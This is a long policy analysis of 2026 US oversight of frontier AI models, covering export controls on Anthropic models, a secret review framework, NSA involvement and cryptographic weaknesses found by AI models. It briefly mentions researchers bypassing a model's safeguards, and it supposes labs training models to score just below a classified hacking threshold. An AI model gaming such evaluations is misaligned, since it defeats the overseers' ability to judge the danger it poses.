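Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chipmakers from supplying certain Chinese customers. They are private, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they often precede a public rule. Using one against an AI model, and against every foreigner in the world, was new.

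Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds some factual support for using the second power, since the models' reported hacking abilities would obviously interest such a service. But that regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to cover all foreigners everywhere.

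A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Customers send text to Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers and get text back, but the model's weights never leave those servers. The Commerce Department had told companies in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none. The department could reply that the opinions dealt with ordinary software, and that a foreign spy who can use a hacking tool remotely doesn't need a copy. These are good reasons to change the law, but they are less convincing as evidence that existing law already covers remote access.

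Members of Congress from both parties asked about procedure. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published, four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said that letters imposing such controls don't need one.

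Anthropic would have had a difficult but not hopeless case in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies, so a judge could not have asked only whether Lutnick's reasons were good enough. But a company can generally still argue that an official went beyond what Congress authorized, and the remote access problem would have supported that argument. A free speech claim looks weaker, because Bernstein wanted to publish a program he had written, whereas Anthropic was selling the use of one.

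One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The company, which has employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls about a week later, which left little for a judge to stop. The government had also backed down before a final ruling in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, although it was already suing the Pentagon. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may learn from this that cooperation is faster than litigation. It was faster here, but the two disputes differed. In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic give up two limits it held on principle. Lutnick wanted a repair and closer cooperation, and Anthropic had been saying for some time that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair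 and transparent process for doing so, and by settling it gave up a chance for a court to rule in its favor on that point.

Other labs could see how much leverage the department now had. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate, given that the June executive order is voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

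### The effect on allies

The order made no exception for allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in friendly countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Its wording also covered British government testers, who had helped check Fable's safeguards before the launch. The partial lifting on 26 June restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. Four days later, after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about extending access to its foreign partners. Allied defenders therefore waited longer than American ones for a tool that finds flaws in software they all use.

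G7 leaders met in France during the shutdown, and Amodei attended. *Trump's shadow AI policy*, from Axios, reports much talk there of "tech sovereignty", the idea that a country should not depend on American AI companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a new European Union package with similar aims and a plan for a fully British frontier model, which a group of companies including BAE Systems had just announced. Both plans had other causes, but the shutdown gave their supporters a strong example of the risk of depending on American companies.

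Allies may not be able to do much about it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that the cost of training a leading model at least doubles every year. They suggest that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep freely downloadable models in reserve. They also think the immediate damage was limited, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic mistakes such as unpatched software and default passwords. An ally that lost Mythos 5 for a few weeks could still fix those mistakes.

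### Whether candor is punished

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thought the government's process was poor but unlikely to improve, and that Anthropic should therefore adapt. He said the company "needs to shut up about how dangerous its models are" and that governments do not like being told about a cyber apocalypse.

The order could lead labs to disclose less about their models. Anthropic had publicly explained what its models could do to the world's software, and had admitted at the launch that somebody would probably get past the safeguards. When somebody partly did three days later, officials treated it as an emergency. A cautious lawyer at another lab might conclude that the next launch post should leave out such admissions. The order also applied only to the two models that Anthropic had announced. According to the America First Policy Institute, some reports suggest that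 a newer Anthropic model finished training in late June without any controls. If so, foreign employees could have used that model freely while the order kept them from using the older ones. A lab that reads the order this way has a reason to announce models later, or to keep them for its own use.

The opposing argument is that silence would have hurt Anthropic more. Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing Fable 5, and would presumably have found it whatever the launch post had said. Officials would then have learned from a third party that a company had sold the public a powerful hacking tool without telling anyone. Anthropic also could not have recruited dozens of organizations to repair their software without explaining why they should hurry. Milder language did not protect OpenAI, which described GPT-5.6 as better at fixing flaws than at attacking. Officials still asked it that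 month to limit the model's release.

Hiding a powerful model might also lead to stricter rules. The America First Policy Institute calls it unacceptable for companies to have powerful models that the government doesn't know about. One of its proposals would require top labs to submit a model to agencies including the NSA as soon as it outperforms all their other models. If officials discovered that a lab had hidden a dangerous model, Congress and the president would probably find that proposal much more attractive.

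The second argument seems stronger for a model's abilities, which are hard to hide once people use the model. The first is stronger for admissions about weak safeguards, which outsiders may not discover for months. But by the administration's own account, officials were angry about how Anthropic responded when they called. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that an administration will be tough on a company that leads the conversation on AI safety and then seems reluctant to address a safety concern. On this view, Anthropic's candor hurt it indirectly, by raising the standard officials held it to.

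Anthropic changed its tone for a while. In April and early June it wrote confidently about the dangers and its precautions. On 12 June it called the order a misunderstanding and said the government had not followed a fair or transparent process. By 30 June it was describing a "constructive resolution" and looking forward to deeper collaboration. It still insisted that the bypass had been minor and that the rules should be written into law and apply equally to every lab.

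Anthropic did not stop talking about risk. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August, after an investor criticized the company on a podcast Sacks co-hosts, Amodei replied with a long public post defending its views on regulation and its habit of talking about AI's dangers. Anthropic may be an unusually poor test of whether such orders silence companies, since its warnings are a large part of its reputation. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that labs' warnings about their own models are partly marketing, in which case a lab that stopped giving them would hurt its marketing. Uren had also advised Anthropic to say yes the next time officials asked it to reconsider its safeguards, and the promises it made on 30 June come much closer to following that advice.

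## The unpublished US process for reviewing new models, 2026

Ten days before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked labs to show officials their strongest models voluntarily and included a clause that seemed to rule out mandatory licenses for new AI models. By the end of June, officials had caused one lab to withdraw two models and persuaded another to postpone a launch. In August, officials finished the rules for these reviews, but they showed the rules only to selected companies and have refused to publish them.

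### What Trump ordered on 2 June

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is three pages long, and much of it concerns the government's own computers. Trump told agencies to strengthen their defenses and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate repairs to software flaws. Section 3 covers the review of new models.

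Officials had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting White House advisers and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn how its model did or how close it came to the threshold.

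Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners jointly with officials. The conditions of access include confidentiality, intellectual property protection and nondisclosure. These conditions seem meant mainly to protect the labs, which would be handing over their most valuable product, but they also give officials a reason not to tell the public what they find.

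Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, although many press reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access lasts. In principle, a lab and the government could agree to keep a model among themselves and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

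Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another provision preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control. Trump also included a standard provision that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a lab that felt forced to delay a launch could not sue on the basis of section 3(c).

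### The canceled signing in May

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May, with the heads of the leading labs in the Oval Office. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to last-minute calls, including one from David Sacks that morning. Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing system and help China catch up. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

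The leaked draft already contained the disclaimer about licenses, but it gave the government 90 days with each model, a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that companies had recently released six models within three months. The final order reduced the period to 30 days, which was critical to winning over industry skeptics, according to press accounts that Just Security cites.

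Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted Trump to sign the draft order. They thought it was about as mild as a government response could be, and that without it officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Sacks, by contrast, worried about what the order might become. Trump signed it, but within a month officials were negotiating case by case with OpenAI.

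### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make its next model, GPT-5.6, generally available on 26 June. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. But one official said the administration had asked Anthropic to delay Fable 5 earlier that month.

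OpenAI complied and announced that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, with a wider release planned in the coming weeks. Sam Altman began his own post with "Bad news" and explained that the company had intended an open launch. OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, and its executives told reporters that the voluntary framework did not exist yet. Officials had therefore asked OpenAI to follow the procedure before they finished writing it.

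About 20 companies got the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself said customers had to get government clearance first. OpenAI's announcement described the companies as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as though OpenAI had merely sent officials a list. Waiting for approval goes further than disclosing customers, because it lets officials decide whom a company may sell to.

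CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, again citing one unnamed source. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

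The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously. Fable 5 was still offline when officials made the request, and OpenAI had seen what the Commerce Department could do to a lab that had annoyed the administration. No one has produced evidence that an official threatened OpenAI with export controls. The company may also have minded the delay more than the idea of review. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a policy paper on governing frontier AI, and an executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced models. The available evidence suggests that officials applied informal pressure and that OpenAI accepted it partly because it wanted a predictable process.

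Officials had been inconsistent. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model whose abilities rivaled those of Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI met much less political resistance than Anthropic had. Officials may have worried less because OpenAI announced the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers. But officials had published no criteria, so other labs could only guess which launches would meet resistance. On 21 July Google announced that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, apparently to avoid such resistance.

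### The framework that officials finished in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order had classified the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, which outside experts had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not intend to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

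The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies in Washington. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those attending. Another Fortune reporter's source said only a handful of companies attended. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

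People who attended or heard about the meetings soon told reporters some of what was discussed. The right-hand column below comes mainly from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), so it reflects what people remembered of a briefing.

| | Executive order, June | Framework, August, as leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
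| Who reviews them | The NSA's director decides which are covered | Officials from several agencies |
| Access during the 30 days | Confidentiality and protection against insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees |
| Open models | No separate rule | Excluded |
| Trusted partners | Lab and government choose them together | Still unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

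A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves, while anyone can download an open model. The leaked definition of a covered model may go well beyond hacking, since "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The people who described it said neither that phrase nor "state-of-the-art" was clearly defined. A lab would have trouble telling on its own whether its next model qualified. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewers would then see something close to what customers would get, but any delay would come when it is most expensive for the company.

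The limits on employees' access could be the most demanding part. Axios did not specify whose employees they would cover. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes the report to mean the lab's own staff, who would then have limited access to their newest model while the government examined it. This would address the common complaint that AI rules ignore what labs do with models before release. But the 30 days begin only when a lab plans to release a model, so a lab could presumably keep using one it had no plans to release.

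*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages that month. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly all of them blacked out and learned little except that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had been involved in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the national cyber director's office had declined to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy.

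### What CAISI stopped publishing

The government was testing private labs' models before the 2026 review process began. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the office that became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests. CAISI still published some of its findings, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

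In June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. There is stronger evidence that publication did stop. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November an Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

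By then the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about whether the testers could remain independent.

The pause made the labs' own accounts harder to check. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, readers had no CAISI report to check this against. After OpenAI's extra testing, the public learned that the government had approved GPT-5.6, but had no published evaluation to consult. In both cases, officials gave the public less information than before, even though the lab had told them more.

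*CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) argues that research published by the office makes American developers more competitive. Developers can learn from government tests of other companies' models only if they can read the results. This is a practical argument for openness that doesn't depend on distrusting the administration.

### The NSA and the "rejected" models

The order let the NSA decide which models are covered. In late August, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has more relevant expertise than any other part of the government. But it also has a reason to exploit software flaws itself, just as it had an interest in breaking DES while evaluating the cipher in the 1970s.

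In October Trump put the intelligence agencies at the center of AI policy more openly. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office oversees the NSA. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (Associated Press, 2026) added that the task force was also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The commission's involvement and this list of groups suggest the task force's work goes beyond testing models for hacking.

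On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He added that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". If officials have rejected models in secret, some labs have accepted a government veto without telling their customers or investors.

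VandeHei makes the claim in a single sentence, without attributing it to anyone, even an unnamed official, and without naming a model, a lab or a date. He had spent the week between Washington and San Francisco and may well have heard it from people in a position to know. But "pulled back" could refer to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and perhaps GPT-5.6, which were public knowledge by July. Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), although it was responding to reports about encryption research. VandeHei's sentence gives reporters and Congress good reason to ask questions, but it is not enough to establish that the government has secretly rejected a model.

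### Whether this is licensing

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Trump has taken control of model releases without a statute from Congress. Officials now decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The program is voluntary "in name only", he writes, because the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other lab. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually disagrees with people like Conner about regulation, also called it a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more arbitrary than anything President Biden had done.

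Conner worries most about favoritism. Under secret rules, a president could give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. He does not claim that either has happened. He also accepts that a different administration might have acted against Mythos, and he wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure rules and court review.

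Just Security's analysis of the order gives a different explanation for why labs cooperate. A mandatory permit with no statute behind it would quickly fail in court, so the system depends on companies agreeing to it. The largest labs have reasons to agree, because they help write the rules and can present themselves as the government's trusted partners, which puts new competitors at a disadvantage. On this view, the big labs are more like partners in a cartel than license applicants. This explanation fits OpenAI's call for mandatory evaluations better than it fits Altman's "Bad news".

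Administration officials have consistently called the framework voluntary, and they can cite the order's text. Section 3(c) disclaims a licensing requirement, and the order sets no penalty for a lab that ignores it. A lab could legally release a model without asking anyone, unless the Commerce Department had sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Many companies with less advanced models will apparently never enter the process.

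"Licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 release better than "voluntary" does. OpenAI was ready to launch, officials asked it to wait, and it launched after they approved. Lutnick had also used the word "approve" about Fable 5. Two cases from one summer don't show that every major release now works this way. The NSA won't name the participants, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a leading lab has since released a model without a review.

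A formal license would be better for the labs in some ways, because applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. A lab that agrees to an informal request can do neither, and it has no order to challenge in court, just as Planet Labs had none when it withheld its pictures. Licensing would also benefit the public, because licensing agencies normally have to explain their decisions.

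### The case for keeping it secret

Officials have more reason to hide the benchmark than any other part of the process. If they published the tests, a lab could train its model to do well on them, or to score just below the threshold, and the results would become a poor measure of how dangerous the model was. Some tests might use unpatched flaws in real software, and publishing those would help attackers. Foreign intelligence services could also infer from a published threshold roughly what level of hacking ability the NSA finds alarming.

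A columnist at Semafor adds that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government an early look at upcoming models. That could help it with both cyberattacks and cyberdefense, work it would want to keep private anyway. But he thinks the secrecy does not inspire confidence, since regulators don't use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars. He suspects there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify that an AI model is safe.

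These are good reasons for hiding test questions, but not for hiding how companies become trusted partners, what happens after the 30 days, or whether a lab can object to a decision. An attacker would learn little from those details, and by withholding them the White House has made it harder to notice if officials treat two similar labs differently.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. As a compromise, it proposes keeping the tests classified but having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess them, while the government's standards institute publishes criteria for trusted partners. The research centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, but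 they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch technical errors, but they would be less reliable in criticizing the agency if it used its power unfairly.

### Small and open-source developers

Companies left out of the discussions had a more immediate complaint, that their largest competitors knew the rules and they didn't. A small developer cannot prepare for a threshold it has never seen, or know whether to seek trusted-partner status. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the order contained no criteria for choosing partners and advised companies to position themselves by approaching the relevant agencies early, which is easier for those with an office in Washington.

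Developers of open models were unsure whether their exclusion helped or hurt them. Nolan reports that it spares them a review that their closed competitors have to go through. But cautious customers may prefer a model that the government has examined, and some companies that work with open models didn't know whether they could submit one voluntarily. Open developers did have a powerful ally in Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's staff attended the August meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before.

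Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the reviews, "where it can be seen and questioned". That would help small American developers understand the rules, but it would do little about the open models that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies have little reason to give an American agency access to their models for a month before release, and the government can't recall a model once it is available to download.

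## Encryption weaknesses found by unreleased AI models, 2026

By 8 December, when the NSA denied slowing AI, Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted finding weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. They had kept nearly all the details between themselves and the government. A few days before the admission, Anthropic had published an unrelated discovery about newer encryption that is still replacing the old. Many people confused the two discoveries, partly because officials and the labs said so little about the weaknesses in everyday cryptography, which mattered sooner.

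### How the old and new encryption work

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. They use public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. Each computer picks a secret number, calculates a second value from it and sends that value openly. The calculation is easy, but working backward to the secret number would take far too long.

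Elliptic curve cryptography, which dates from the 1980s, uses points on a particular kind of curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. A computer adds an agreed starting point to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. Repeated doubling lets it finish in a fraction of a second, even if the secret number has 77 digits. An eavesdropper trying to recover the secret number from the published point has no comparable shortcut. On a well-chosen curve of the usual size, the best published method takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, a number with 39 digits. Programmers use many different curves, and some are weaker because they are smaller or have special features that an attacker can exploit.

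Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. Cryptographers trust a curve because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If somebody finds a faster method, every program that uses the curve becomes less secure, however carefully its programmers wrote it.

A large quantum computer would offer a faster way to break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. Nobody has built one big enough, but spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. NIST, the US government's standards institute, therefore published "post-quantum" replacements in 2024. The most important ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. As far as anyone knows, finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is very hard in so many dimensions. Both standards use grids with extra internal structure to shorten the keys.

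### What Anthropic published on 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices containing results found by an unreleased Claude model. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of such systems. Martin reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That number has more than 300 digits, so no one will ever carry out the attack in its present form.

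Cryptographers still took the attack seriously, because people usually improve an attack once they have seen it. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The standards are supposed to protect secrets for decades. About 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM, usually combined with an older algorithm.

Anthropic had shown the results beforehand to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers. The panel published its own assessment and advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption. Anyone could read the papers and check the proofs by computer.

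### What the labs and officials already knew

According to VandeHei, the government and the labs had been privately discussing a more urgent problem since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

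The labs seem to have found this particular weakness after the summer talks. The *New York Times* reported on 7 December that Anthropic had discovered it in October and OpenAI had largely replicated the finding in November, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). If both accounts are right, the summer talks were about what the models might soon do, and officials had some warning before anyone found a specific attack.

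Rumors spread for two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, including false claims on social media that somebody had broken RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer, posted that he had seen a "very significant" result but that it did not concern RSA. When Anthropic released the papers, they seemed to explain the rumors, and many readers could reasonably have concluded that only future encryption was at risk.

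### Mixed warnings on 2 December

Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice research.

The agencies said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because a weakness that only a rich government can exploit is a serious danger to military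 secrets but a small one to somebody shopping online. The agencies did not explain this. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, came closer on 4 December, when he told reporters that there was no current concern about criminals carrying out such an attack.

The NSA also published technical guidance, mainly for operators of the government's most sensitive networks. It told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and it had never approved them for those networks. Readers who wanted to know which algorithm had failed treated the guidance as a list of candidates. Futurism, a technology news site, ran a headline saying that the NSA said the labs had "broken major encryption protocols".

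Bitcoin fell sharply after the announcement. Its owners had reason to worry because they authorize payments with elliptic curve signatures, and the labs had not said whether elliptic curves were involved. When the labs issued a more reassuring statement on 5 December, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then fell back by mid-afternoon. Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, warned that fraudsters offering fake "migration" services were a greater danger to ordinary owners than the discovery itself.

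### The joint statement of 5 December

The *Financial Times* reported on 3 December, before Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken publicly, that their models had found the weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse, a British official whose agency the NSA had briefed, confirmed to the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The American agencies had told the public less about the discovery than Whitehouse had.

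In their statement, the companies confirmed the newspaper's report and wrote that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". So nobody had planted them, unlike the flaw the NSA apparently planted in Dual EC, but anybody else could have found them, perhaps years ago. The companies also ruled out any connection with the lattice papers and said the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

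The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates, but they also left out the names of the affected algorithms and the cost of an attack without saying so. A bank's security staff would probably find the algorithms' names the most useful of these details. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" or work out how long users went without a warning.

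Anthropic had dealt with a similar problem in April by publishing hashes of its secret findings about software flaws and promising to release the documents later. A hash of the new findings would have let the companies prove the dates later without revealing the findings now. The Anthropic and OpenAI statement includes neither a hash nor a promise to publish.

The companies' phrase "close consultation on what to disclose and when" could mean they asked officials for advice but decided for themselves, or that officials had a veto. The companies also said they had emphasized the need to move "responsibly and quickly", which suggests they pressed for speed. But VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected.

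Altman described a less equal relationship in a podcast released the next day. He called encryption a special case and said the government had "correctly" decided that it should choose "who sees what when." He was talking about code-breaking research in general, but if the same rule applied to the December disclosures, the government had more control over them than "consultation" suggests.

Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, after previously planning to take several years. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Because the move is expensive, the companies' hurry suggested to outsiders that they didn't consider the danger remote, though they may also have wanted to set an example.

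### What reporters later learned about the algorithm

*The New York Times* reported on 7 December that the target was elliptic curve cryptography. People familiar with the matter described "a serious mathematical attack". Some said it was not just theoretical and would not require a quantum computer. One thought it affected only a weaker version of the technique. The newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness was, and the companies referred its reporters to their joint statement.

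These accounts are hard to reconcile with VandeHei's, in which the labs had not broken encryption but might be able to at great expense. Both could be true if the attack works against weak curves now and might be extended to stronger ones, but no source has said so.

As of 8 December, neither the labs nor the government had said which curve the labs attacked. Stone reports that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, has called the curve BN254 insecure. Cryptographers lowered their estimate of BN254's strength about a decade ago, so the foundation's warning doesn't establish that the labs attacked it. Nobody has said that Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, is affected.

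### The reported request to pause

The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptographic breakthroughs. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause, though it was unclear whether all of them had. The same day, Reuters cited two unnamed people as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. According to the Reuters story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November.

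The Straits Times reported in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) that the NSA said on 8 December it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The agency said it was helping the labs defend themselves against foreign spies. It added, in the statement it gave to Lotz for *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026), that the labs' technology could now "be developed at full speed with confidence". But DiMolfetta noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial could be sincere even if it had, because an official might believe that a halt in one small field does not slow technology in general.

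The evidence for a request is fairly strong. Several news organizations reported it, although they may have shared some sources, and neither the NSA nor the labs directly denied it. Altman publicly defended the government's right to make such decisions. The extent of the pause is less certain. The *Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit further work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, which would restrict the work without stopping it.

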